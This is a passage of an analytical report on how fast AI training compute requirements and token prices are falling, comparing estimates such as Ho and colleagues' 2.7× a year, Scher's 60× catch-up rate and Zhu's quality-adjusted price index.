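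*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (Byrnes, 2026) makes the most sceptical case. Byrnes thinks improvements to the core learning method since 2018, excluding the Transformer itself, add up to less than 10×, or about 30% a year. He considers the eight-month halving mostly an artefact of the scale effect that Gundlach and colleagues found. He also doubts the estimate by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that methods improve about 4× a year, because he suspects it counts some gains twice. For example, a company might use 60% of its chips' peak speed, buy a larger cluster on which this drops to 40%, and then write better software that restores 60%. The company could call this a 1.5× improvement, but it has only returned to its original share of peak speed on more chips, so multiplying the 1.5× by the growth in compute counts the gain twice.

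Byrnes checked his account against nanochat, a small open project that matches GPT-2's score on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for $73 of computing. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train in 2019. He suggests that this 600-fold drop could consist of 6× from cheaper hardware, 5× from better learning methods, 2.5× from software tuned to the chips and 8× from better data. The factors multiply to 600 because he chose them to fit, and he describes himself as far from an expert. Patel and Han's experiment is better evidence for his position, because it used a different method and put the gain from model designs at a similar 24% a year.

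Much of this dispute is about what counts as algorithmic progress. This report includes better data, so Byrnes's 30% and Ho and colleagues' 2.7× are rates for different things. A developer who can get good data benefits from both better data and better algorithms. But data gains may be harder to copy when companies keep their best text private. They may also not lower the loss on Wikipedia articles if the new text teaches models to solve mathematics problems.

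### Controlling for the developer

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, address Whitfill's objection by giving each major developer its own term in the regression. They use 809 models from October 2022 to March 2025 and replace loss with the score on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. To keep the relationship between score and compute close to a straight line, they convert each score into log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones.

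Ten times more compute raised the log-odds by 0.79. With compute and developer held constant, models from the last third of the period outperformed those from the first third by as much as 7.5× more compute would have achieved. The midpoints of the two thirds are about 19 months apart, so training efficiency improved roughly 3.5× a year. That is close to Ho and colleagues' figure, despite the different test and later period.

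The differences between developers were larger than the shared progress. Mertens and colleagues estimate that Microsoft got 60 times as much out of its compute as a typical small developer, and DeepSeek 2.3 times. Within a single company, models at the 90th percentile were 41 times as efficient as models at the 10th. Some of these differences probably come from training on the output of stronger models, which Mertens and colleagues say can be part of a developer's advantage. The best models' compute, though, had grown almost 5,000-fold and explained 80% to 90% of their performance.

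| Estimate | What stays constant | Period | Annual factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Accuracy of AlexNet | 2012–2019 | 1.7× |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Accuracy on images | From 2012 | 2.5× |
| Ho and colleagues | Loss on three texts | 2012–2023 | 2.7× |
| Patel and Han | Score on ten easy benchmarks, small models | 2019–2025 | 1.9× |
| Mertens and colleagues | MMLU-Pro score, same developer | 2023–2024 | 3.5× |

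Estimates that track the smallest model to reach a given score are much higher. Epoch AI's essay lists one of 16× a year.

### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

Public datasets contain few of the largest companies' models, because these companies rarely disclose compute or loss. OpenAI released some of this information in November 2026, when *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reported the loss of its base models, which have finished pretraining but not the stages after it. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that companies use loss to agree on safety limits.

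*OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) describes the losses of 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. According to the article, GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce major results in mathematics. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of 37%, 40% and 47% for the correct next token.

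METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, fitted two straight lines to the series. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast. At the slower rate, the loss would have fallen by about 0.07 over the three and a quarter years before the break, which is less than the 0.08 drop from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 alone. So the early decline was one drop followed by a plateau. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, likewise sees little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later.

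The sevenfold figure is a change in how fast loss falls. It does not mean that algorithms improve seven times as fast, and the data cannot separate better algorithms from more compute. Ho and colleagues' method needs each model's training compute, but OpenAI's chart has only dates. Raschka wrote that he would "love to see" the same plot with training FLOP on the horizontal axis. Researchers could then check whether the newer models lie below the old scaling curve or further along it.

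Converting the series into effective compute, which combines the two, is also difficult because the result depends heavily on the assumed loss floor. With an assumed exponent of 0.1, the fall from 0.91 to 0.76 requires about 6 times as much effective compute if the floor is zero and about 95 times as much if it is 0.5. Ho and colleagues could ignore the floor because it made little difference in their data, but it matters much more for a company whose models may be getting close to it.

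gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a commenter on the forum LessWrong, argues that the break has an ordinary explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. When it solved the problem in early 2026, it could apply two years of accumulated research at once and use computing power that had been waiting for a larger run. This fits the shape of the series, although gw does not claim to have established it. If it is right, the fast segment is partly a delayed gain and a poor basis for a forecast. The average from GPT-4 to the model at 0.76 is about 0.04 to 0.05 a year, around twice METR's early rate.

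The measurement may also have changed. Models split text into tokens differently, and a model with longer tokens makes fewer but harder predictions, so its loss per token can rise even if the model is no less capable. Mowshowitz notes a concern that the series may not correct for OpenAI's switch to a new set of tokens with GPT-4o. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, suspects that the curve's shape is partly an artefact, and one of his objections is that newer models train on more code. Ivanov (2026), in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, found little support for that objection among open-weight models. Losses on code, web pages and other text moved together, and the choice of text barely affected his results.

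### What loss leaves out

Companies now put a large share of their effort into post-training, the stages after pretraining that teach a model to follow instructions and solve problems. One such stage is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success. Kaplan (2026), who published Anthropic's loss curve in reply to OpenAI, notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss does not depend on post-training.

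Pretraining loss does not capture large gains in capability. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models with about the same pretraining loss, GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3. Their capability scores were 127 and 149, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that frontier progress on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score, almost doubled in speed from April 2024. OpenAI's pretraining loss was nearly flat at the time.

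Since then the opposite has happened, and loss has broken its trend while the capability indices have not. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR tentatively explains this by differences in how much models gain from producing more tokens before they answer. Loss scores one prediction at a time, so it does not measure this ability.

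Ivanov has tried to measure how much capability progress is not reflected in loss. He took 19 open-weight reasoning models from January 2025 to July 2026 and predicted their ECI scores from the base model's loss and the release date. At a fixed loss, scores rose 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points for the best open-weight models overall. About half of the progress (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%) therefore came from something other than lower loss. He is unsure whether the share is the same for closed models.

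Nobody has reliably converted post-training gains into an annual compute factor, because companies seldom publish how much compute they spend on post-training. Epoch AI's essay cites work that puts the one-time gain from early reasoning models at roughly 10× on some science and mathematics benchmarks. It also cites Anthropic's informal estimate of 3× a year for post-training as a whole, which Anthropic gave without supporting calculations. Ho's own guess for all training is 10× a year, with an 80% range of 2× to 50×.

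Distillation, in which a model trains on the outputs of a stronger "teacher" model, causes a different kind of error. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the training compute. In a dataset of models, this looks like an efficiency gain of more than 30×, because researchers usually count only the smaller model's training compute. Only developers with access to the teacher's outputs can get this saving, and it cannot extend the frontier as a true gain in effective compute would, because someone has to train the teacher first.

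## Measuring the fall in training compute for a fixed benchmark score

Researchers can use benchmark scores to measure falling compute needs without a scaling law. They pick a score, find the first model that reached it, and look for later models that reached it with less training compute. The catch-up rate is how fast the lowest training compute used to reach that score falls over time. It describes how quickly developers with smaller budgets can match a capability that another developer already has.

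Efficiency at the frontier is harder to measure. It is the improvement in the most capable models that comes from better methods rather than extra compute. A researcher would have to know how much compute a 2022 method would have needed to match a 2025 model, and nobody ran that experiment. If someone had, the 2025 model would have matched an existing model instead of advancing the frontier.

Researchers estimate the missing comparison instead. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), a team at Epoch AI scored models on a common capability scale and fitted a simple formula:

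> capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k is the gain from compute and b is the quality of the methods. The team estimated k from three families of Meta's Llama models, because Meta had trained the models in each family with the same recipe at several sizes. The average k was 0.168, and b rose by 0.297 a year among frontier models. Dividing the yearly rise in b by k gives 1.77 log points, which means the training compute needed for a fixed score fell about 6× a year. The three families give separate estimates of 4×, 5× and 20×, and each family contains only four models.

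Policy writers often combine the two kinds of estimate in a single range. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, gives 3× to 60× a year for the fall in compute needed to reach a given capability. The low end comes from Ho and colleagues' work on pretraining, and the high end is a catch-up rate. Over three years, the low end compounds to a 27-fold fall and the high end to a 216,000-fold fall.

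### Why followers need less compute

A developer that follows a leader can distil the leader's stronger model, as in the DistilBERT example, or use it to generate training text, and the stronger model's compute is usually not counted. The follower also knows that the result is possible and often has some idea of how the leader achieved it.

The owner of the stronger model can refuse access to it, as Anthropic reportedly did when it cut off OpenAI employees from its Claude models. The Rosetta Stone paper left distilled models out of its main estimate to measure what compute achieves at the frontier. A forecaster interested in catch-up has no reason to leave them out, since followers will use existing models whenever they can. Companies seldom disclose distillation, so nobody can cleanly separate distilled models from the rest. Including the distilled models only moved the paper's estimate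 from 6× to 5×.

The training compute estimate for DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, an open-weight model from September 2025, depends heavily on which training is counted. According to *DeepSeek Cuts Inference Costs*, the developers started from an earlier DeepSeek model, trained it on about 100 billion more tokens and then distilled five specialist models into it. Epoch AI puts its training compute at 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, close to its figure for a DeepSeek model released four months earlier, so the estimate evidently includes the original training run. Counting only the new work would have shown a large but meaningless fall in training compute.

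Choosing the model that needed the least training compute at each date also steepens the trend. The 7.5× gain that Mertens and colleagues found covers only progress that all developers shared. The least compute used to reach 15% on MMLU-Pro (after adjusting for guessing) fell 50-fold among major developers, and nearly 8,000-fold when small developers are counted too. Their data cover two and a half years, so these falls amount to at least 5× and 40× a year. The additional decline comes from developers and individual models that used compute unusually efficiently. Followers can copy shared progress more easily than they can copy these gains.

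### MIRI's estimate

The highest well-known estimate comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI. Scher combined Epoch AI's estimates of training compute with scores on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, which then averaged ten benchmarks.

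For each score at five-point intervals on the index, Scher listed the models that had reached at least that score with less compute than any earlier model had used to reach it. He then fitted a straight line to the logarithm of their compute against release date. The slope is the catch-up rate at that score.

| Score reached | Models on the line | Period | Annual factor | Scher's weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
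| 5 | 7 | Mar 2023–Aug 2025 | 16× | 5 |
| 10 | 3 | Mar 2023–Apr 2024 | 70× | 5 |
| 15 | 6 | Mar 2023–Jul 2025 | 11× | 8 |
| 20 | 8 | Mar 2023–Jul 2025 | 8.6× | 9 |
| 25 | 7 | Jul 2024–Jul 2025 | 210× | 9 |
| 30 | 5 | Dec 2024–Sep 2025 | 17× | 8 |
| 35 | 5 | Jan 2025–Sep 2025 | 26× | 8 |
| 40 | 6 | Jan 2025–Sep 2025 | 17× | 8 |
| 45 | 6 | Feb 2025–Sep 2025 | 30,000× | 8 |
| 50 | 2 | Aug 2025–Sep 2025 | 2.1× | 0 |
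| 55 | 2 | Aug 2025–Sep 2025 | 11× | 0 |
| 60 | 2 | Aug 2025–Sep 2025 | 5.7× | 0 |

Scher chose the weights by judgement. He gave more weight to higher levels, because he thinks they matter more and that the data on weak models are patchy, and none to levels where only two models define the line. The weighted mean of the slopes is 1.76 orders of magnitude a year, or 57× (rounded to 60× in the title), which means the compute needed halves about every two months. The median of the twelve levels is 16× a year, a halving every 2.9 months.

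Most of the gap between 57× and 16× comes from two rows, the levels at 45 and 25. The weighted mean falls to 25× without the level at 45, and to 17× without both. The 30,000× figure is a fitted drop of about 330-fold over less than seven months, extrapolated to a full year. At the other extreme, the 2.1× figure comes from two models released five weeks apart, with compute that differed by about 7%.

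The twelve rows are also not independent evidence. The lines for scores of 5, 10, 15 and 20 all start with GPT-4, which scored 21.5, because the data contain no earlier, weaker model with both a score and a compute estimate. A smaller model could surely have scored 5 in March 2023, so those lines start too high and fall too fast. Five other lines end on the same day in September 2025.

Errors in the compute estimates also do not cancel out, because a line through the models with the lowest estimates favours those whose compute was underestimated. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* page gives a margin of 3× either way for estimates it labels "confident" and 10× for those it labels "likely". Scher's main analysis uses both groups. An early version of the analysis produced a rate of about 200× until Scher found wrong entries for two models. With only the confident estimates, the mean is 47× and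 the median 13×.

Scher checked the trend against two of Alibaba's Qwen models. Qwen2.5-72B took about 8.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Qwen3-30B-A3B, released seven and a half months later, took about 7.8 × 10²³ FLOP and scored higher. That is an 11-fold reduction, equivalent to about 46× a year. The comparison is useful because both models come from one developer and Scher worked out their compute by hand, but he chose models near the efficiency frontier, so it is weak evidence about the typical case.

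The Rosetta Stone paper had already applied the same direct method to its own capability scale. It found rates from 2× to 400× a year, with a median of about 10×, and described the method as quite unreliable. Scher replied that the paper's preferred method rests on only twelve Llama models. Neither method has much data behind it, and the two medians, 10× and 16×, are much closer to each other than to 60×. Scher's overall estimate is also lower than his headline figure. He expects about 20× a year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 200×.

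### Objections to the estimate

In the comments on Scher's post, Rohin Shah, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, challenged the analysis. He argued that Meta's Llama 3.1-405B and xAI's Grok 3 drove the result. He said many people think their developers used enormous amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods, which would make the models easy to match with much less. Shah suggested giving one rate for catching up with Llama or Grok and another for catching up with GPT, Claude or Gemini.

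When Scher recalculated without the two models, the mean fell from 57× to 44× and the median stayed at 16×. Shah accepted that his claim was wrong, but he still thought that one or two models should not be able to move the mean so far. When Scher included Grok 4, whose compute estimate is more speculative, the result for one level was more than 10¹⁶× a year. The Rosetta Stone paper explains that OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after Grok 4, with similar performance and about a fifth of the compute. Compounded over twelve months, a fivefold fall becomes 5¹², or about 244 million. The gap arose because xAI had used far more compute than it needed, not because methods improved that much in a month.

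Missing data can bias the rate in either direction. OpenAI's o1 reached Grok 3's level earlier, plausibly with less compute, but it is missing from the data because it has no good compute estimate. Including it would probably make the line at that level less steep. Shah expects the omissions to lower the measured rate on balance, since some missing models are probably efficient ones that would pull the later part of a line down.

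Shah also gave two reasons to think that the method overstates catch-up. Developers train newer models with particular benchmarks in mind, and benchmark questions and answers leak into training data over time. A newer model can then match an older one on the index but be worse at other tasks. Scher accepted both points. The size of these effects is unknown, and they apply to any measure that holds a benchmark score constant.

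The most interesting disagreement was about reasoning models, which use more compute after training. Qwen3-30B-A3B cost about a tenth as much to train as Qwen2.5-72B, but it generated about 60 million tokens to complete the index, compared with 8.5 million for the older model. At the prices Scher thought fairest, completing the index cost about $38 with Qwen3-30B-A3B and $3.40 with Qwen2.5-72B, so part of the cost had moved from the developer to the user.

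Scher is not very concerned about running costs because he focuses mainly on catastrophic misuse, where whether a model can do something at all matters more than whether it can do it cheaply. He cites research in which language models developed working cyberattacks for about $24 each. Shah replied that running costs are not yet irrelevant for current models and that they do matter for economically useful tasks. Scher's treatment seems right for forecasting who could train a dangerous model. But a forecast of who could afford to use a model heavily also needs to account for running costs, which may have risen and which the catch-up rate leaves out.

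### The forecast for September 2026

Scher offered to bet on his estimate, and Shah responded with his own forecast. Both started from DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, which was released on 29 September 2025 and scored 65.9 on the index in Scher's data. They predicted the least training compute used for any model that would score 65 a year later.

| | Central forecast | Fall from 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 80% interval |
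|---|---|---|---|
| Scher | 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP | 20× | 1.9 × 10²² to 1.9 × 10²⁴ |
| Shah | 3 × 10²³ FLOP | 13× | 6 × 10²² to 1 × 10²⁴ |

Readers can no longer get the answer from the index, because Artificial Analysis has kept replacing the tests. VentureBeat reported that version 4.0 dropped MMLU-Pro and two other widely used benchmarks. In September 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) removed GPQA Diamond because the best models had nearly reached its ceiling. *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* now lists nine tests, and none of the original ten remains unchanged. Third-party sites that copy the index later showed the same DeepSeek model at 32.9 and then at 25.4.

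The starting score of 65.9 is also doubtful, because the ten benchmark results on LLMBase's *V3.2 Exp (Reasoning)* page average 57. Scher may have given V3.2 Exp the score of the stronger DeepSeek-V3.2, which DeepSeek released two weeks before he collected his data in mid-December 2025.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) allows a rough check because it puts old and new benchmarks on one scale. Epoch AI's *DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp* page lists an ECI score of 144 for that model. Alibaba matched this score five months later, on 25 February 2026, with a much smaller model, according to Epoch AI's *Qwen 3.5 Flash (hosted 35B-A3B)* page. Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.5 35B A3B* page lists 36 billion parameters for the smaller model, which uses only 3 billion for any one token.

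Epoch AI has no compute estimate for this model. Its predecessor, Qwen3-30B-A3B, also uses about 3 billion parameters per token and took about 7.8 × 10²³ FLOP to train. If this model took the same amount, the compute needed had fallen about 5× in five months. That fall is within both forecast intervals but smaller than both central forecasts, with seven months of the forecast period left. By the rule of 6 FLOP per parameter per token, Shah's central forecast corresponds to about 17 trillion training tokens and the top of his interval to about 56 trillion.

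In Epoch AI's table, DeepSeek-V3.2, Kimi K2 Thinking, Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro do have training compute estimates. All four score above 144, and their estimates run from 4.2 × 10²⁴ to 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Anyone who repeated Scher's method on these four alone would conclude that the compute needed had not fallen.

The small Qwen model is better evidence, since one model trained with little compute is enough to show that a capability now takes less compute to reach. It suggests that the compute needed falls by well over 3× a year. But its ECI score has a confidence interval of about 141 to 149, and the match is less convincing if the forecast should have started from DeepSeek-V3.2, which scores 146.6. The forecasts probably held within their wide intervals, but the data are not enough to tell whether 13× or 20× was closer.

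### Small models that match larger ones

Model size gives another measure of catch-up, and developers publish it far more often than training compute. Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, compare models by capability density:

> capability density = effective parameters ÷ actual parameters

A model's effective parameter count is the number of parameters a reference model would need to get the same score. To find it, Xiao and colleagues trained small reference models of 5 million to 800 million parameters and fitted a curve from size to loss. These models were too weak to score above chance on most benchmarks, so they used existing open models to fit a second curve from loss to score. Any model's score can then be converted to a loss with the second curve, and that loss to an effective parameter count with the first.

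Xiao and colleagues measured the density of 29 open models on five benchmarks and found that the highest density doubled about every 3.3 months, or roughly 12× a year. For example, MiniCPM-1-2.4B, released four months after Mistral-7B, matched it with 35% of the parameters. They acknowledge that the exact rate depends on the benchmarks and the reference models. They also extrapolate their curve far beyond the largest model they trained.

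A 12× gain in density can come with a smaller fall in training compute, because developers often train small models on more text. Between the two Qwen models Scher compares, the parameters used per token fell about 24-fold but training compute fell only 11-fold, so the newer model must have been trained on roughly twice as many tokens. Density is a better guide to the cost of running a model than to training compute.

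Xiao and colleagues also found that distillation and pruning (removing parameters from a finished model) usually produce a model with lower density than the original. Distillation could still be a cause of catch-up, because a distilled model can take far less compute to train than its teacher even if it achieves less per parameter.

Newer models reason better for their size, but the gains in density do not seem to extend to factual knowledge. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) tested 100 open-weight models from September 2023 to June 2026 on factual questions. If the Densing law held for facts, accuracy at a given size would have risen about 15 percentage points a year. It rose by less than 2, which was not distinguishable from zero.

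The small Qwen model fits this pattern. It answers 20% of the questions correctly on SimpleQA Verified, a test of factual recall. Alibaba's 235-billion-parameter model from July 2025 answers 40%, although the two score within a point of each other on the ECI. The training compute needed for a capability that depends on remembering many obscure facts is therefore likely to fall much more slowly than the catch-up rate implies, unless the model can look the facts up.

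## Measuring the price of tokens

Most organisations that use AI buy tokens rather than train models, so their costs depend on the seller's prices and how many tokens they use. Three kinds of index track the price of tokens. Matched-model indices follow the posted price of each model, spending averages are buyers' bills divided by the tokens they used, and quality-adjusted indices estimate the price of a constant level of capability.

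### What a posted price contains

A provider posts several prices for one model. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026) lists the prices of ten models in September 2026. Anthropic charged $5 per million input tokens for Claude Opus 5 and $25 per million output tokens. It charged $0.50 per million for repeated input that the model had recently processed, because it could reuse the stored KV cache. Storing the text the first time cost $6.25 per million. A customer who sent the same text twice therefore paid a total of $6.75 per million tokens of text with caching and $10 without it.

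The ratios between input, output and cached-input prices differ between companies. Output cost five times as much as input for Anthropic's Opus 5, six times as much for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and about three times as much for GLM 5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. Cached input cost a tenth of the normal input price at Anthropic and Google, but almost a fifth for GLM 5.3.

Thinking tokens complicate the output price, because the customer may never see them. If a model costs $10 per million output tokens and produces 4,500 hidden thinking tokens before a 500-token answer, the customer pays $0.05, or $100 per million visible tokens. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, expects price lists to combine visible tokens, hidden tokens and adjustable thinking time, which would make sellers harder to compare.

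A model can have several posted prices at once. Zhu describes a new model with a discounted launch price from its developer, another price on a site that collects price lists, and others from resellers. To avoid mixing them, Zhu follows one fixed sales channel for each company.

### Blended prices

Researchers usually want one price per model, so they average input and output prices using an assumed mix of tokens. The table shows how much the assumed mix matters for two invented models. Model A costs $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, and Model B costs $3 and $6. For both, cached input costs a tenth of the regular input price.

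| Input tokens per output token | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $6.00 | $4.50 |
| 3 | $4.00 | $3.75 |
| 10 | $2.73 | $3.27 |
| 10, with 80% of input cached | $1.42 | $1.31 |

Model A is cheaper than Model B only in the third row. Caching makes Model B cheaper again because cached input costs so little that most of the blended price comes from output tokens. Model A's blended price ranges from $1.42 to $6.00, although its list prices stay the same.

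The mix of input and output tokens also affects the measured rate of decline. If Model A's seller halved only the output price, the blended price would fall 42% with one input token per output token, 31% with three and 17% with ten.

Zhu assumes three input tokens per output token, but actual use can be far from that. *Demand for LLMs* (2025) reports token counts from OpenRouter, a marketplace through which developers use many companies' models. The ratio of input to output tokens was about 15 for state-of-the-art models, about 10 for fast, cheap ones and 56 for Anthropic's models. The assumed ratio made a modest difference in Zhu's data, where the quality-adjusted price fell 0.44 log points a year with one input token per output token, 0.50 with three and 0.57 with ten.

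### Following the same models

A matched-model index compares each model's price with its own price a month earlier:

> monthly change in the index = average of ln(price this month ÷ price last month), for models on sale in both months

Zhu used this method to estimate that prices fell by 0.07 log points a year. (The August version of the paper reported 0.10, for a period that also included August 2026.) Sellers mostly keep the prices of existing models unchanged. Of the 203 models that Zhu could price in both July and August 2026, 72% had the same lowest price in both months.

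A new model enters the index only in its second month, so its launch price is never compared with the prices of the models it replaces.

Zhu's index also gives every listing equal weight, because public data rarely show how much buyers spend on each one. Roytburg (2026) reports in *The latest ‘crack in the thesis’ for the trillion-dollar AI boom* that OpenAI has cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80% since launch. Zhu's data for July 2026 contain 295 listings, so a cut of that size to one of them would lower the index by about 0.5%, however many customers used the model.

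### What buyers paid

Spending averages include discounts, caching and the actual mix of tokens. They fell much faster than posted prices in 2026.

| Series | What it covers | Period in 2026 | Fall in average price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ramp | Businesses' spending on OpenAI and Anthropic | Late February to October | 48%, from $1.22 per million tokens |
| Silicon Data | More than 400 models | Late May to October | 54%, from $2.07 per million tokens |
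| OpenRouter | Paid use of the marketplace | Early January to mid-November | 83% |

Ramp manages corporate spending, and Silicon Data publishes price indices for AI. The figures for both come from Phillips (2026), *The AI boom has a new complication*, and the OpenRouter figure comes from EconoTimes' *OpenRouter Paid Token Use Rose 44-Fold as Average Prices Fell* (2026). The Ramp and Silicon Data declines are measured from a peak, so converting them to annual rates would exaggerate the trend. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* (September 2026) gives a peak of $1.15 in March and a price of $0.68 six months later. A separate Ramp page gives an average of $0.72 for April. If the two calculations are comparable, nearly all of the fall happened within a few weeks of the peak.

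These measures of price per token can fall when sellers cut prices, buyers choose cheaper models or more of the input comes from the cache. All three happened in 2026. Roytburg reports that the average price businesses paid OpenAI fell 38% from 1 August to early September, to $0.48, while the price they paid Anthropic fell 22%, to $0.90. Over roughly the same weeks, the share of tokens going to the most advanced models fell from 53% to 45%. Even if those models cost three times as much per token as the rest, this shift would have lowered the average by only about 8%. Price cuts, caching and switching between similar models probably lowered it more.

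Silicon Data's head of research, Steve Hou, partly attributes the fall in its index to buyers moving to open models. That shift cannot explain the fall in Ramp's index, which covers only OpenAI and Anthropic. Ramp estimates that just 3.6% of the businesses on its platform use open-source models.

Caching is probably the main reason businesses pay so much less than the posted price. In April 2026, Ramp's customers paid an average of $1.00 per million tokens for Claude Opus 4.6. If Opus 4.6 had the same price list as the later Opus 5, at least 89% of those tokens must have been cached input, unless customers received large discounts. Chris Clark, a co-founder of OpenRouter, told Phillips that the growing use of agents lowers average prices because agents reuse a lot of earlier text. In the invented example, caching 80% of the input cut Model A's price by 48%, the same percentage as the fall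 in Ramp's index.

The average price of tokens also depends on how models are weighted. The Grid's *Basket Unit Cost* (2026) gives a price of $5.11 per million tokens on 22 October 2026, the day Phillips reported that Silicon Data's index had dropped below $1. The Grid weights each model's posted price by the money spent on it, so expensive models have most of the influence. Dividing the total spending it recorded that day, $32.0 million, by the 28.1 trillion tokens gives $1.14 per million. Salas's *LLM Token Expenditure Index* describes Silicon Data's index as expenditure-weighted, but Phillips calls it volume-weighted, which fits a price below $1 much better.

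Average spending per token is a good guide to what sellers earn per token. EconoTimes reports that token use on OpenRouter grew 44-fold during the year while spending grew 7.6-fold. Among Ramp's customers, spending on tokens was flat in August and September even though use kept growing, and *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) reports that AI spending rose 1.65% in October. But the average doesn't show whether buyers are getting the same capability for less money or have switched to less capable models.

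### Holding quality constant

To separate the two, Zhu estimates each model's capability from its benchmark scores. The data contain 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models from 86 providers, mostly recovered from archived web pages, and 4,605 scores on 64 benchmarks. Only 500 of the models have both a price and enough scores to use.

Few models have taken the same tests, so Zhu uses a method from educational testing that can compare students who sat different exams:

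> log-odds of a model's score = sharpness × (capability − difficulty) + error

Each benchmark has its own difficulty and its own sharpness, which is how strongly it separates good models from weak ones. Each model has a single capability, and the estimation finds the values that best fit all the scores together. Ten benchmarks with results for both older and newer models link the generations. A second formula relates capability to price:

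> ln(price) = constant + b × capability + month effect

The coefficient b measures how much more sellers charge for a more capable model, and the month effects show how the price of a given level of capability changes. Zhu fits the formula to overlapping 13-month periods because b fell by about half over the period the data cover.

The quality-adjusted price fell 0.51 log points a year, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.11 to 0.89. All of this decline came from better models, since the average posted price rose 0.07 log points a year. The average capability of the models on sale rose by 1.46 standard deviations in 18 months. At the typical value of b, 0.56, that improvement was equivalent to a price fall of about 0.82 log points, or 0.55 a year. Zhu's month-by-month calculation gives 0.58 a year, and subtracting the 0.07 rise in posted prices leaves the quality-adjusted decline of 0.51.

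Most of the difference from the August version's 0.73 comes from one month, August 2026, when Zhu took prices from live web pages instead of archived ones. The listings changed almost completely between July and August, so the index fell sharply even though the typical model's price had not changed. The November version leaves that month out.

The decline was also uneven. Half of it came in February and September 2025, when models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano entered the data. The index did not fall between January and July 2026, just before OpenAI and Anthropic announced the price cuts that Ramp recorded. An average over so few drops is a weak basis for a forecast.

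Weighting by use could considerably raise the estimated rate of price decline. For 56 models with usage data from OpenRouter in 2025, the quality-adjusted price fell 1.94 log points a year (about 7×) without weights and 3.07 (about 22×) with them. Buyers evidently moved towards the models that offered the most capability for the money, but the sample is small and covers one marketplace.

### Dropping suspect benchmarks

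Zhu checked whether models from different years with the same estimated capability scored differently on a benchmark, a possible sign that its questions had leaked into training data. Six of the nine linking benchmarks that Zhu could test this way showed such differences. Leaks could explain them, but so could other differences between models from different years.

Removing the six benchmarks hardly changed the ranking of models (the rank correlation between the old and new capability estimates was 0.998), but it slowed the estimated price decline. The table gives the annual fall in log points, with the annual factor in brackets, for three ways of handling errors in the capability estimates.

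| Treatment of errors | All ten benchmarks | Without the six |
|---|---|---|
| Use random draws from the likely range (Zhu's planned method) | 0.51 (1.7×) | 0.34 (1.4×) |
| Pull uncertain estimates towards the average | 0.75 (2.1×) | 0.35 (1.4×) |
| Ignore the errors | 0.89 (2.4×) | 0.38 (1.5×) |

The August version estimated the shift at 0.49 log points a year. In the November version it is 0.40 or 0.51 under the last two methods, but under the planned method it is only 0.17, with a confidence interval that includes zero.

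The index can change so much while the ranking stays the same because it depends on how far apart the models are in capability. When all ten benchmarks are used and errors are ignored, a model one standard deviation more capable than another costs about 2.7 times as much. Without the six, it costs only 1.6 times as much. The formula then puts a lower value on improvements in capability, so releasing a better model at the same price counts as a smaller price cut. Zhu cannot say which set of benchmarks is right, so the quality-adjusted decline could be anywhere from about 1.4× to 2.4× a year, before allowing for the confidence intervals.

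### Price tiers

Du tries to account for quality more simply, by sorting models into price tiers. It fits a separate exponential curve to each tier's input prices, using about 60 launches and price changes since 2020.

| Tier | Time for price to halve | Annual factor | Share of variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economy, under $0.50 | 1.10 years | 1.9× | 19% |
| Middle, $0.50 to $5 | 1.55 years | 1.6× | 31% |
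| Flagship, over $5 | 3.59 years | 1.2× | 3% |

Du concludes that prices in the two cheaper tiers fell faster than the pace of Moore's Law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Flagship prices follow no clear trend, partly because companies launched reasoning models at high prices. Reasoning models cost 31.5 times as much as other models on average over four quarters, but the quarterly ratio ranged from 83 down to about 0.5 in the quarter when DeepSeek-R1 launched at $0.55.

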